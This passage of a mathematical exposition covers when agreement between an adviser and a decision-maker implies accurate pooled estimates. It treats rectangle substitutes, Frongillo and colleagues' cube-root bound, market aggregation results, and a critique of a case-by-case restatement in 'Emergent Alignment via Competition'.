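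This result differs from the one by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis because it involves rounding. Their result depends on exact estimates, so it fails for the slightly uneven dice once the estimates are rounded. Under rectangle substitutes, the first two decimal places of the estimates have to be nearly enough.

Many ordinary situations fail this test. In Aumann's example of two people who toss the same coin, an adviser's estimate of 2/3 may come from three heads in four tosses or from one head in one toss. Suppose the decision-maker got one head in four tosses. The pooled estimate is then 1/2 if the adviser tossed four times and 3/7, or about 43%, if the adviser tossed once. The adviser's estimate is 2/3 either way, so it can't stand in for the adviser's signal.

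The condition therefore excludes advisers whose estimate may rest on a lot of evidence or a little, if the decision-maker can't tell which from the number and the difference affects how they should combine it with their own information. This problem can't arise when the outcome is yes or no and the signals are independent given the outcome. Any two of the adviser's signals that lead to the same probability must then have the same likelihood ratio, so they change the decision-maker's odds by the same factor. The coin tosses don't meet the independence requirement, because they are independent given the coin's bias but not given the result of the next toss.

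Passing this test doesn't establish the condition. In the two-alarm example, a party's estimate is 9% if their alarm sounded and 0% if it didn't, so each estimate reveals the whole signal, but the signals are still complements under squared error.

### Weak, moderate and strong substitutes

Chen and Waggoner define three grades of substitutes, which differ in what counts as a further piece of information. For weak substitutes, each piece is a whole signal, and the value of a signal must never rise as a person acquires more of the others. With two parties and squared error, this condition is the inequality at the start of this section.

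Moderate substitutes also covers exact facts about a signal, such as whether the barometer reads above or below 30. Strong substitutes adds noisy hints, such as the barometer reading plus a random error. Each version implies the weaker ones. The strong version suits markets, where a trader can add randomness to a bid and so reveal only a noisy version of what they know.

A small change in the stakes can turn weak substitutes into weak complements. In one of their examples, a player guesses the results of two fair coin tosses and can receive two signals. Both signals show the first toss. Each also contains a different one of two random bits whose exclusive-or gives the second toss. Suppose a correct guess earns 1.1 points for the first toss and 1 point for the second. The first signal the player receives raises the expected score by 0.55 and the second adds 0.5, so the signals are weak substitutes.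 If the stakes are swapped, the gains are 0.5 and 0.55, and the signals are weak complements.

Someone selling one of these signals to a player who has the other could also determine whether the two act as substitutes or complements by leaving out part of the signal. Leaving out the random bit makes the signal a duplicate of what the player already has, while leaving out the first toss makes it useful only in combination with the player's signal. The moderate grade takes account of such omissions, and the two signals are neither moderate substitutes nor moderate complements under either set of stakes.

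For two parties and squared error, moderate substitutes means that the rectangle inequality holds for every disclosure one party makes while the other stays silent. This condition excludes the example with the coin and the bits, and it is sufficient for the argument about exact estimates. Rectangle substitutes also requires the inequality to hold when both parties have disclosed something, as they will have after a conversation. Frongillo and colleagues describe strong substitutes as a different strengthening of the weak version, because it allows for noise rather than disclosure on both sides. They also note that Neyman and Roughgarden used a similar definition in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), which is about combining forecasts with methods that remain reliable across many possible relationships between the forecasters' signals.

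### Substitutes for every decision

Under an older definition, from *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013), two signals are substitutes only if each becomes less valuable in the presence of the other in every decision problem, not just under a particular loss. The paper characterises such signals in general and gives explicit conditions for the case where the state of the world and both signals each have two possible values.

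Few signals meet this condition, as the two alarms illustrate. Suppose an operator can keep the machine running, which has a utility of 1 if there is no fault and 0 if there is, or shut it down for a fixed utility. Without any alarms, the operator keeps it running. The table compares squared error and logarithmic loss with two such decisions, one where shutting down has a higher utility and one where it has a lower utility.

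| What the alarms are for | Worth of the first alarm | Added worth of the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the probability, squared error | 0.0008 | 0.0041 | complements |
| Estimating the probability, logarithmic loss (bits) | 0.0326 | 0.0283 | substitutes |
| Deciding on a shutdown with utility 0.98 | 0.0078 | 0.0018 | substitutes |
| Deciding on a shutdown with utility 0.7 | 0 | 0.0040 | complements |

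When a shutdown causes little disruption, a 9% chance of a fault justifies it, so one alarm provides most of the benefit and the second only prevents some unnecessary shutdowns. The operator needs a probability above 30% to justify a highly disruptive shutdown, and one alarm can never raise it that high.

Chen and Waggoner criticise the older definition on these grounds. Temperature and dew point are complements for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but probably substitutes for someone deciding how warmly to dress. The share prices of two technology companies are substitutes for an investor considering a technology-sector fund, since either price indicates how the sector is doing. They are complements for an investor choosing between the two companies, who needs to compare them.

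They also prove that if signals are moderate substitutes for every decision problem, then each signal alone must lead to the same probabilities as all of them together. The main step in the proof generalises the costly shutdown example. If combining signals can produce a more extreme probability than any one signal can, there is some decision that only the more extreme probability would change, so the first signal is worthless for that decision but a later one is valuable. Advisers who have anything to add to each other therefore can't be substitutes for every purpose, and a decision-maker has to check whether they are moderate substitutes for the quantity being estimated.

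## Why agreement then implies a small error

Under rectangle substitutes, two parties whose estimates are close to each other must also both be close to the pooled estimate. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the mean squared gap is g, the decision-maker's mean squared estimation error is at most six times the cube root of g:

E[(P − D)²] ≤ 6g^(1/3).

The adviser's error has the same limit, because the condition is symmetric between the two parties. The limit holds whatever they said before their estimates came close, even if they never spoke. In the paper's units, where parties ε-agree if g/4 is at most ε, the limit is 10ε^(1/3), with the 10 rounded up from six times the cube root of 4, or about 9.5.

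### The proof for first estimates

Suppose that, before the parties speak, the adviser gives only a rough version of its estimate. The two estimates are usually close, so the decision-maker can nearly always guess this rough version in advance, and hearing it changes little. The substitutes condition ensures that the rest of the adviser's signal is then worth little too. The whole signal is therefore worth little to the decision-maker, and under squared error its value equals the mean squared estimation error, so that error is small.

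To make the rough version precise, we cut the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals and let the adviser name the one that contains A. We have to choose the cuts carefully, because if the adviser always says 0.4999 and the decision-maker always says 0.5001, a cut at 0.5 would always put them in different intervals.

A cut placed at random between 0 and 1 falls between the two estimates with probability |A − D|, which averages at most √g, the root-mean-square gap. We instead place N − 1 cuts, each at random within its own window of width 1/N, with the windows centred on 1/N, 2/N and so on. A cut confined to a window is up to N times as likely to land near any given point, so the expected number of cuts between the estimates is at most N√g. At least one fixed placement of the cuts has an expected number no higher than this. With that placement, the estimates fall in different intervals with probability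 at most N√g, and no interval is longer than 2/N.

Let M be the decision-maker's estimate after the adviser names an interval. By the identity for squared errors,

E[(P − D)²] = E[(P − M)²] + E[(M − D)²].

The term E[(P − M)²] is the amount by which the rest of the adviser's signal reduces the expected squared error of someone who knows the interval and the decision-maker's signal. By the substitutes condition, this is at most the reduction for the observer, which equals the average squared distance between A and the observer's new estimate. A and that estimate both lie in the named interval, so they differ by at most 2/N. Hence E[(P − M)²] is at most 4/N².

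The term E[(M − D)²] is the average squared revision when the decision-maker hears the interval. Fix the decision-maker's signal, and let q be the probability, given that signal, that the adviser names a different interval from the one containing D. Write M₁ for the new estimate if the adviser names the same interval, and M₂ for the average new estimate if it doesn't. The present estimate is the average of the possible new ones, so

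D = (1 − q)M₁ + qM₂, and therefore M₁ − D = q(M₁ − M₂).

The expected message thus moves the estimate by at most q. An unexpected message can move it by up to 1, but arrives only with probability q. The average squared revision is therefore at most (1 − q)q² + q, which is at most 2q. The average of q over the decision-maker's signals is the probability that the parties fall in different intervals, so E[(M − D)²] is at most 2N√g.

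Together these give

E[(P − D)²] ≤ 4/N² + 2N√g.

More intervals make the adviser's message more informative but harder to guess. Setting N to g^(−1/6) makes the right side 4g^(1/3) + 2g^(1/3) = 6g^(1/3), which is the bound in the theorem. If that N isn't a whole number, rounding it up does not raise the total above this bound.

For example, if g is 0.000001, the root-mean-square gap is 0.001 and N is 10. Then no interval is longer than 0.2, and the parties fall in different intervals in at most 1% of cases. The two terms are at most 0.04 and 0.02, so the mean squared error is at most 0.06.

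The proof uses the substitutes condition only once, for the case where the adviser has named an interval and the decision-maker has disclosed nothing. This step fails in the earlier example with the coin and the bits, because the adviser's interval reveals the coin.

### Any conversation

The full rectangle condition is needed once both parties have spoken. Whatever they said, the possible signals consistent with the transcript form a rectangle. Every rectangle inside it is also a rectangle of the original table, so the condition still holds within it. The proof for first estimates therefore applies to the parties' current estimates, with g replaced by the mean squared gap among the cases that fit the transcript.

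To get a limit for the whole conversation, we average over transcripts. The cube root rises ever more slowly, so the average of the cube roots is never more than the cube root of the average. For example, if half of all transcripts end with no gap and the other half with a mean squared gap of 2g, the average cube root is about 0.63g^(1/3). The limit of 6g^(1/3) therefore holds with g as the overall mean squared gap at the end of the conversation.

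This also means that parties who agree closely cannot later drift far apart, as they might without the condition. Under the condition, close agreement puts both estimates near the pooled estimate, and further messages can't increase either party's mean squared error, so both stay near the pooled estimate and therefore near each other. If the mean squared gap between them is g at some point, it is never more than 24g^(1/3) afterwards.

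### How loose the limit is

A mean squared estimation error can't exceed 0.25, the largest possible variance here, so the limit of 6g^(1/3) is useful only when it is below 0.25. That requires g to be below about 0.00007, or a root-mean-square gap below about 0.0085. Parties whose estimates typically differ by one percentage point therefore get no guarantee beyond the 0.25 maximum. To guarantee a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points, the root-mean-square gap can be at most about 0.00007.

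Part of this looseness is easy to remove. Numbers in an interval of length 2/N have a variance of at most 1/N², so E[(P − M)²] is at most 1/N² rather than 4/N². M differs from M₁ only with probability q, and it has a smaller average squared distance from its mean, D, than from M₁, so the average squared revision is at most q rather than 2q. These changes reduce the constant from 6 to 2, but the cube root remains.

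The limit is much looser than necessary when the pooled estimate is a sum of independent pieces. Pieces that both parties know cancel out of the gap between their estimates, leaving only the private pieces, so g is the variance of the adviser's private pieces plus the variance of the decision-maker's. The decision-maker's mean squared error is the variance of the adviser's private pieces. The two parties' mean squared errors therefore add up to exactly g, and neither can exceed it. In the two-test example, g is 0.125 and each party's mean squared error is 0.0625.

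The table gives these limits as root-mean-square errors. "None" means that the limit is above 0.5, which no such error can exceed.

| Root-mean-square gap | Constant of 6 | Constant of 2 | Sum of independent pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |

Neither Frongillo and colleagues nor Neyman, who presents the same proof in his thesis, shows whether 1/3 is the best possible exponent. A limit proportional to g holds for sums of independent pieces, but not in general. For example, suppose each party has an instrument that reads high or low. The instruments agree in 99% of cases, and matching readings are only weak evidence about the outcome. When the readings conflict, the adviser's is always right.

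| Adviser's reading | Decision-maker's reading | Share of cases | Adviser's estimate | Decision-maker's estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 49.5% | 0.564 | 0.554 | 0.56 |
| low | low | 49.5% | 0.436 | 0.446 | 0.44 |
| high | low | 0.5% | 0.564 | 0.446 | 1 |
| low | high | 0.5% | 0.436 | 0.554 | 0 |

With two signals each, the condition needs checking only on the whole table. It holds there, because the adviser's signal is worth 0.0031 to the decision-maker and 0.0041 to the observer. The decision-maker's mean squared error is 0.0031, about 13 times the mean squared gap of 0.00024. Nearly all of that error comes from the 1% of cases where the readings conflict and the decision-maker is off by 0.55.

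The ratio grows without limit as conflicts become rarer. If the readings conflict in a small share η of cases, and the pooled estimates for matching readings are as close to 0.5 as the condition allows, then g is about 2η² and the mean squared error is about η/4. The error therefore shrinks only in proportion to the square root of g, so the best exponent that works for all signals satisfying the condition is between 1/3 and 1/2.

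### Closeness to an outside observer

A much tighter limit is available to a decision-maker who can compare the adviser with the imaginary observer. Averaging the substitutes condition over all transcripts gives

E[(P − D)²] ≤ E[(A − O)²],

where O is the observer's estimate at the end of the conversation. If the adviser's estimate is typically within 0.1 of the observer's, the decision-maker's root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. No cube root appears, because the condition applies directly. The intervals in the main proof were needed only to get from closeness between the parties to closeness with an observer.

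Frongillo and colleagues include a version of this result but don't use it as their definition of agreement, because if one party says 25% and the other says 30%, we can tell how far apart their estimates are, but not how far either estimate is from the observer's. Finding the observer's estimate requires the prior and the transcript, while a record of past estimates is enough to find g.

It is also harder for the parties to be close to the observer than to each other. Suppose both have seen the same medical test and haven't spoken. Their estimates match exactly and neither has any error, but both are 0.25 away from the observer, who hasn't seen the test. This limit would show that their error is zero only after they reported the result.

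### When the condition nearly holds

Few real pairs of signals are likely to satisfy the condition in every rectangle. Frongillo and colleagues therefore define an approximate version, which allows the inequality to fail by up to δ on average. The average is over the rectangles in any division of the table of signal pairs, so a large failure in a rectangle that rarely comes up adds little to it. The limit on the mean squared error then becomes 6g^(1/3) + δ.

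The example with the coin and the bits shows that the extra term can't be smaller in general. Once the adviser has disclosed the coin, the inequality fails by 0.09, and no division of the table makes it fail by more, so δ is 0.09. The parties always agree exactly, so g is zero and the limit is 0.09, which equals the decision-maker's mean squared error.

The same example shows why the result is hard to apply. Here δ is the estimation error, so a decision-maker who could calculate it would not need the theorem. The approximate version is most useful to someone who has a separate reason to think that δ is small, such as knowing how the signals arise.

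A small δ can also hide large errors in rare cases. For the two fault alarms, which are complements under squared error, δ is only 0.0033 because faults are rare. But when both alarms sound, each party's estimate is about 41 percentage points too low.

### Rare catastrophes

Squared error understates how serious a mistake is when the event is both rare and very harmful. In the earlier example of a catastrophe, suppose the pooled estimate is 1 in 100 and the decision-maker's is 1 in 10 billion. The squared error is about the same as if the pooled estimate were 51% and the decision-maker's were 50%.

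Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence distinguishes the two cases. It is the extra logarithmic loss a forecaster should expect from using one probability when another is correct. The divergence is about 0.25 bits for the catastrophe and 0.0003 bits for the estimate of 50%.

Frongillo and colleagues extend the theorem to KL divergence and a wide class of similar measures. Agreement now means that the average divergence of the two estimates from their midpoint, ε, is small. The signals must satisfy the rectangle condition under logarithmic loss, which they do if they are independent given a yes/no outcome. The expected divergence of the decision-maker's estimate from the pooled estimate is then at most a constant times ε^(1/3)(log 1/ε)^(2/3), which is again a cube root up to the logarithmic factor.

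The proof has the same outline, but its intervals must be short as measured by the divergence rather than similar in length, because a step of 0.01 near 0 or 1 can matter far more than the same step near 0.5. The divergence must also satisfy a weak form of the triangle inequality, so that the divergence between two distant estimates can't vanish when we split the path between them into many small steps. Squared error and KL divergence both satisfy this inequality.

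The constants are even less favourable than before. For a yes/no outcome, the expected divergence can't exceed one bit anyway, so the published limit is informative only when it falls below one bit, which requires an ε of less than about 0.0000002 bits. An ε that small corresponds to a typical gap of about a twentieth of a percentage point between estimates near 50%. The paper also adapts Aaronson's exchange of "low", "medium" and "high" to produce agreement by the new measure. For an ε of 0.01 bits, the parties need at most about a million messages, however large their signals are.

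### How much the condition does by itself

An obvious objection is that the small error comes mostly from the substitutes condition and very little from agreement. Under that condition, one estimate rounded to the nearest tenth, which takes four bits, already guarantees a mean squared error of at most 0.01. To guarantee the same error through the agreement theorem, the parties would run Aaronson's exchange, in which each message takes one of three values, with a tolerance of one billionth. That could take up to a trillion messages.

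Frongillo and colleagues also show that the condition fails for any question that requires the parties to exchange a lot of detail. Suppose the two signals together settle a yes/no question, as the two coins settle whether they match. If the adviser rounds to the nearest percentage point, a decision-maker who picks the more likely answer is wrong only when the estimate is off by at least 0.5. With a mean squared error of at most 0.0001, this happens in at most 1 case in 2,500.

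The paper acknowledges that faster exchanges exist, but argues that people often don't get to design the exchange, and that repeated announcements of estimates resemble processes that occur anyway, such as the movement of market prices. The paper also calls it "remarkable" that procedures meant only to produce agreement also produce accuracy.

The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, and a decision-maker with an AI adviser has a further reason to care about the theorem. Working out what a rounded estimate implies takes detailed knowledge of the common prior, but the theorem for first estimates doesn't require this calculation. A decision-maker who forms estimates correctly from their own signal, and has a record showing that the adviser's estimates are close to theirs, can keep their own estimate and still have a limit on its error. But the record has to show a gap of well under one percentage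 point, and it doesn't confirm the substitutes condition.

### False consensus with several parties

Kong and Schoenebeck independently proved a related result for any number of parties whose signals are independent given the outcome. They measure what a party has yet to disclose by the mutual information between its signal and the outcome, given the transcript. If this is at most ε bits for each of n parties, their signals together add at most nε bits about the outcome to what the transcript provides. With three advisers at 0.01 bits each, someone who knew all three signals would have at most 0.03 bits more information about the outcome than someone who had only followed the conversation.

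As the previous section showed, knowing one of these signals never makes another more valuable. If the observer learns the parties' signals one at a time, each adds at most what it would have added alone, so the total is at most the sum of the separate amounts. This still holds after any conversation, because the signals stay independent given the outcome.

We can check this limit with the two alarms. Before anyone speaks, each alarm is worth 0.0326 bits to the observer, so together they can be worth at most 0.0652 bits. Their actual combined worth is 0.0609 bits.

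This limit grows in proportion to ε, but it doesn't sharpen the cube-root theorem, because it uses a different measure of agreement. Kong and Schoenebeck measure consensus by comparing each party with an observer who has only the transcript, which is the logarithmic counterpart of closeness to an outside observer. Two silent parties with the same informative signal agree perfectly with each other but have not reached consensus in this sense.

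If the parties take turns announcing exact estimates of a yes/no outcome, they need at most 2/ε rounds to reach agreement, or 200 rounds when ε is 0.01 bits. The number of rounds is limited because each informative announcement reduces the observer's uncertainty, which starts at no more than one bit.

The result doesn't carry over directly to squared error. The proof relies on mutual information being symmetric, meaning that a signal carries as much information about the outcome as the outcome does about the signal. Kong and Schoenebeck note that the corresponding measures for other losses may not be symmetric. The conclusion can also fail, as it does for the alarms, which are complements under squared error.

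### Market prices

In one common prediction market design, the price is the current forecast, and traders take turns revising it. Once the outcome is known, each trader is paid according to how much their revision improved the forecast's score, or pays if it made the score worse. Kong and Schoenebeck show that under a logarithmic score, a trader's expected payment for a revision equals the mutual information between what the trader reveals and the outcome, given the earlier prices. So if no trader expects to earn more than ε by revising the price, no single trader's signal could add more than ε of information about the outcome. If the signals are independent given the outcome, a small ε therefore means that the price is close to the pooled estimate.

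This assumes the traders reveal what they know, but they may earn more by waiting. Suppose the owner of one alarm can trade both before and after the owner of the other, who reveals everything on their turn. Revealing the alarm immediately earns 0.0326 bits on average and waiting earns 0.0283, so the owner has no reason to delay. With the two coins whose exclusive-or determines the outcome, revealing first earns nothing and revealing last earns a full bit. Traders therefore tend to trade at once when their signals are substitutes, like the alarms, and to hold back when they are complements, like the coins.

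Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, found that the price of a separable security ends up at the pooled estimate even if traders time their trades for profit. His traders know enough between them to determine what the security is worth. A security is separable unless some prior could make every trader always have the same estimate of its value, even though its actual value may be different. The exclusive-or of two coins is not separable when each trader sees one coin, because with fair coins both traders always estimate 1/2.

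Ostrovsky proves that the price of a separable security converges to the pooled estimate in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no trader could gain by being the only one to change strategy. For a non-separable security, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to the pooled estimate.

His argument again follows an observer who sees only the prices, and whose beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while two different values were still possible, separability would guarantee that some trader could expect to profit from revising the price, by an amount that would not shrink towards zero as trading went on. A trader who kept passing up such a profit would not be maximising their earnings, so the traders would not be in equilibrium.

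Separability can hold where the substitutes condition fails. The two fault alarms, for example, are complements under squared error. But a security that pays 1 if both alarms sound and 0 otherwise pays in only one state of the world, and Ostrovsky shows that any such security is separable, so its price must converge to the right value. The pooled probability of a fault is about 50% when this security pays and zero when it doesn't, so the price also reveals the pooled estimate of a fault.

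The theorem covers such cases but gives a weaker guarantee. It describes where the price ends up as the number of trades grows without limit, but not how far off it may be after a given number, so two traders with close estimates partway through can't use it to bound their error. The theorem of Frongillo and colleagues does bound the error at every stage, but only for parties whose messages they can both interpret correctly, and it doesn't explain why a profit-seeking trader would send them. They leave open which conditions would make agreement accurate and also give traders a reason to take part honestly.

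Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that separability is fragile too, since a small change in the traders' private information can destroy it. They propose letting traders buy additional signals in every period. As the cost of these signals falls, markets aggregate information about nearly all securities, whatever the traders knew at the start.

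## From one quantity to the expected utility of every action

A decision-maker with ten possible actions needs ten estimates, but the theorem of Frongillo and colleagues bounds the error in only one. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues apply the theorem by treating the utility of each action as a separate quantity. They require the rectangle substitutes condition to hold for each quantity, and the parties exchange lists of estimates with one number per action.

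Write D(a), A(a) and P(a) for the decision-maker's, the adviser's and the pooled estimate of the utility of action a, and O(a) for the observer's. For every action a and every rectangle R, the condition is

E[(P(a) − D(a))² | R] ≤ E[(A(a) − O(a))² | R].

The rectangles are the same for every action because they depend only on the signals. The theorem for one quantity then applies to each action in turn. The theorem allows messages of any kind, so it applies even though most of the conversation is about other actions.

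If the state has only two values, a single check covers every action. Suppose an action has utility 0.9 if the patient has a disease and 0.4 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.4 + 0.5p, where p is the probability of the disease, so both sides of the inequality are 0.25 times their values for p. The condition therefore holds for all actions, or it fails for every action whose utility depends on the state. With three or more states, it can hold for one action and fail for another.

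### Exchanging lists

In each message, the speaker honestly reports the expected utility of every action, given their own signal and the transcript. Both parties report the decision-maker's expected utilities, so the adviser has to know what the decision-maker values. The length of a message depends on the number of actions, not the number of states. If a doctor is choosing among three treatments, each message contains three numbers, even if the patient could have any of a thousand diseases.

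The parties reach "ζ-agreement" (ζ is the Greek letter zeta) when their estimates differ by at most ζ for every action. This is a property of a single case, unlike a small mean squared gap. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues had already shown how long it takes. With m actions, the parties come within ζ of each other with probability at least 1 − δ in at most

K = 3m/(ζ²δ)

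rounds.

The count comes from applying the earlier argument about the imaginary observer to the sum of the observer's mean squared errors for all m actions. This sum starts at no more than m/4. It falls by more than ζ²δ with each message sent while the probability that the parties are more than ζ apart on some action is above δ. So fewer than m/(4ζ²δ) such messages can follow the first announcement, and this bound is a twelfth of the published count.

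The sum matters because the advisers may dispute different actions in different cases. Each action might be in dispute in only a share δ/m of cases, so a count done separately for each action would grow with m² instead of m.

The parties could also exchange only the names of the actions they recommend. Collina and colleagues show that they then need at most 3/(2εδ) + 1 messages to agree on actions to within ε, regardless of the number of outcomes. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 5%, the limit is 3,001 messages, compared with 1.2 million for lists covering two actions with ζ at 0.01. The limit is lower because each message sent during a dispute raises the expected utility of the recommended action in proportion to ε but lowers the squared error only in proportion to ε².

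But the theorem needs a small gap between estimates, and matching recommendations don't guarantee one. In the example of the two medical tests, suppose that waiting is worth 0.2. Both parties' first estimates of the value of treatment are always at least 0.25, so both always recommend it and the exchange of recommendations ends without revealing anything. When both tests are bad, which happens in a quarter of cases, treatment is worth nothing and waiting would have been better by 0.2. The expected regret is therefore 0.05, even though the substitutes condition holds for both actions. Exchanging estimates would have removed this regret.

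### The restated theorem

Theorem 4 of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* says that under the substitutes condition, ζ-agreement implies

|P(a) − D(a)| ≤ 10ζ^(1/3)

for every action. Collina and colleagues attribute this to Frongillo and colleagues, whose theorem limits the mean squared error to 10ε^(1/3) when a quarter of the mean squared gap is at most ε. The restatement keeps the 10 and the cube root, but it puts the gap in a single case where the original has an average, and it bounds the error itself instead of the mean squared error.

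The difference matters because the proof of the paper's main result applies the bound case by case. It assumes that whenever the parties come within ζ of each other, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, all the errors are at most 10ζ^(1/3).

A correct version does follow for the average. If the two estimates of an action's utility never differ by more than ζ, the mean squared gap is at most ζ², so

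E[(P(a) − D(a))²] ≤ 6(ζ²)^(1/3) = 6ζ^(2/3).

Taking the square root gives a root-mean-square error of at most about 2.45ζ^(1/3). This bound depends on the cube root of ζ, as the restated bound does, and has a smaller constant, but it allows much larger errors in a few cases.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the error exceeds t in at most a share E[(P(a) − D(a))²]/t² of cases. With t = 10ζ^(1/3), that share is 6%. So for any one action, the restated bound holds in at least 94% of cases, provided the gap never exceeds ζ.

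The other 6% doesn't shrink as the parties get closer. To make the share of exceptions shrink too, we have to accept a limit on the error that falls more slowly. One such limit is ζ^(1/6), and the share of cases where the error exceeds it is at most 6ζ^(1/3). When ζ is one billionth, the error is at most 0.032 in at least 99.4% of cases, whereas the restated theorem's limit is 0.01 in all cases.

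Both of these results assume that the gap never exceeds ζ, but the exchange guarantees this only with probability 1 − δ. In the remaining cases the gap can be as large as 1, so the mean squared gap may be as high as ζ² + δ. If δ is 5%, the limit on the mean squared error is at least 2.2 however small ζ is, far above the maximum of 0.25. The limit is informative only if δ is below about 1 in 14,000.

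### Matching estimates that are both wrong

A small change to the two-test example shows that the case-by-case version is false. Suppose the treatment is known to work half the time for 98% of patients, whatever their test results. The other 2% have a flag on their record that both parties can see, and for them the two tests matter as before.

| Case | Share of cases | Decision-maker's first estimate | Adviser's first estimate | Pooled estimate |
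|---|---|---|---|---|
| no flag | 98% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| flag, both tests good | 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| flag, only the first good | 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| flag, only the second good | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| flag, both tests bad | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The rectangle substitutes condition holds here. Among flagged patients, the two sides of the inequality are equal, as in the original example. If a rectangle also includes unflagged patients, they add nothing to the decision-maker's error. Any difference between the two groups makes the adviser's estimate vary more, which increases the right side.

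The first estimates match exactly in 99% of cases, so the parties have reached ζ-agreement with probability 99% for every ζ, however small. The restated theorem would require the decision-maker's error to be zero in those cases. But in 1% of cases, the estimates match and both are off by 0.25. In another 1%, they differ and both are off by 0.25.

The original theorem holds in this example, where the mean squared gap is 0.0025 and the mean squared error is half that, 0.00125. The error is small on average because flagged patients are rare, which does not help a patient who is flagged.

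The case-by-case version fails even if the gap is required to be small in every case, as the earlier example of two instruments that almost always give the same reading shows. Suppose the readings conflict in one case in 10 billion, and the pooled estimates for matching readings are as close to 0.5 as the substitutes condition allows. The parties' estimates then never differ by more than about 0.00001, which gives a restated bound of 0.22, but the decision-maker is off by 0.5 whenever the readings conflict.

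One exchange of estimates removes the error in the flagged example, as it did in the original. An exact estimate always removes the error under rectangle substitutes, so if that condition holds for every action, one list of the adviser's exact estimates gives the decision-maker all the pooled estimates.

This largely repairs the argument in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, because the parties in that paper exchange exact lists. The decision-maker's error falls to zero after the adviser's first message, so it is below 10ζ^(1/3) when the conversation ends. This bound follows from the message alone, without using the closeness of the estimates. A decision-maker who only observes that the numbers match, without working out what the adviser's number implies, has only the average guarantee.

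### From errors to regret

Collina and colleagues turn the bound on errors into a bound on utility by accounting for the cases in which the parties fail to come close. The error in those cases is at most 1, so the expected error is at most 10ζ^(1/3) + δ. The decision-maker's expected regret is at most twice this, plus the small loss from choosing at random with the softmax rule. If δ is 5%, those cases add 0.1 to the regret bound. The paper's result for competing advisers adds further terms.

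To bound regret using the average version, we need to bound the largest error among the actions, which may belong to a different action in each case. The square of this error is at most the sum of the squared errors for all m actions, so if the gap never exceeds ζ, the root-mean-square of the largest error is at most 2.45√m ζ^(1/3).

We can also drop the factor of 2, which allowed for errors about both the best action and the chosen one. The decision-maker chooses an action c using only what they know, and given that knowledge, the pooled estimate P(c) is on average equal to D(c). If b is the best action by the pooled estimates, then

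E[P(b) − P(c)] = E[P(b) − D(c)] ≤ E[P(b) − D(b)],

where the last step holds because c has the highest D. The expected regret is therefore at most the expected size of the largest error, or about 3.5ζ^(1/3) for two actions.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which estimating 0.5 for both actions when the pooled estimates were 0.6 and 0.4 led to a regret of 0.2. For 0.5 to be the right estimate, other cases must balance this one. If the pooled estimates are reversed, to 0.4 and 0.6, equally often, a decision-maker who always picks the same action loses 0.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average regret of 0.1.

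### The size of the numbers

With two actions and δ at 5%, the published round count is 120/ζ². The table compares it with the restated bound on the error.

| Largest gap ζ | Rounds K | Stated error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 million | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 120 million | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 12 billion | 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | 120 trillion | 0.1 |

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 1, which takes about 120 million rounds. At one round per second, that is nearly four years. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 10¹⁴ rounds, or nearly four million years. Each halving of the bound requires 64 times as many rounds, because the bound shrinks with the sixth root of K.

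Limiting regret takes even more rounds because of the doubling and the failure probability. Even with ζ and δ chosen to minimize the number of rounds, the parties need about 10¹⁷ to bring twice the expected error down to 0.1.

Much of this comes from how the argument is constructed. If the parties instead stop at the step with the smallest total mean squared gap, as in the earlier exchange for one quantity, the argument needs no failure probability and the average theorem applies directly. For two actions, this guarantees an expected regret of at most 0.1 within about 430 million messages. The sixth root remains, so halving this bound still takes 64 times as many messages.

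Even 430 million is far more than the parties need if the condition holds. Suppose the adviser sends one list of utilities, each rounded to the nearest percentage point. The decision-maker's root-mean-square error is then at most 0.01 for each action, by the rounding argument of Frongillo and colleagues, so the expected regret for two actions is at most about 0.014. The list fits into 14 bits. With ten actions, it would take 70 bits, and the expected regret would be at most about 0.03.

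The round count is therefore useless for planning a conversation. It is still valuable because, although it depends on the number of actions, the tolerance and the failure probability, it does not depend on the size of the signals or the number of possible states. Aaronson's limit for a single quantity is also independent of signal size and the number of states.

This is enough for a proof that only needs to show that some honest conversation could bring the decision-maker close to the best achievable utility. Collina and colleagues use the exchange of lists this way, as a benchmark that any adviser could adopt. The bound doesn't help someone decide how much to trust two matching answers after a five-minute conversation.

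### When the condition holds for only some actions

Whether two signals are substitutes depends on the quantity being estimated, and different actions can depend on the same facts in different ways. Suppose each of two gene variants occurs in half of patients, independently of the other. The decision-maker has tested for the first variant and the adviser for the second. There are two drugs:

| Variants present | Utility of drug X | Utility of drug Y |
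|---|---|---|
| both | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| only one | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The condition holds for drug X because its utility is the sum of independent parts, one from each test. It fails for drug Y, whose utility depends on whether the two results match. Whatever their own tests show, both parties first estimate the utility of drug Y at 0.5. Their estimates agree exactly, but are off by 0.4 every time.

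Exchanging lists happens to solve the problem here. The adviser's estimate for drug X is 0.625 if the second variant is present and 0.375 if it is absent, so the decision-maker can infer the test result from the estimate and then work out the utility of drug Y. An honest report about one action can therefore correct an estimate for another, even though the condition fails for the other action.

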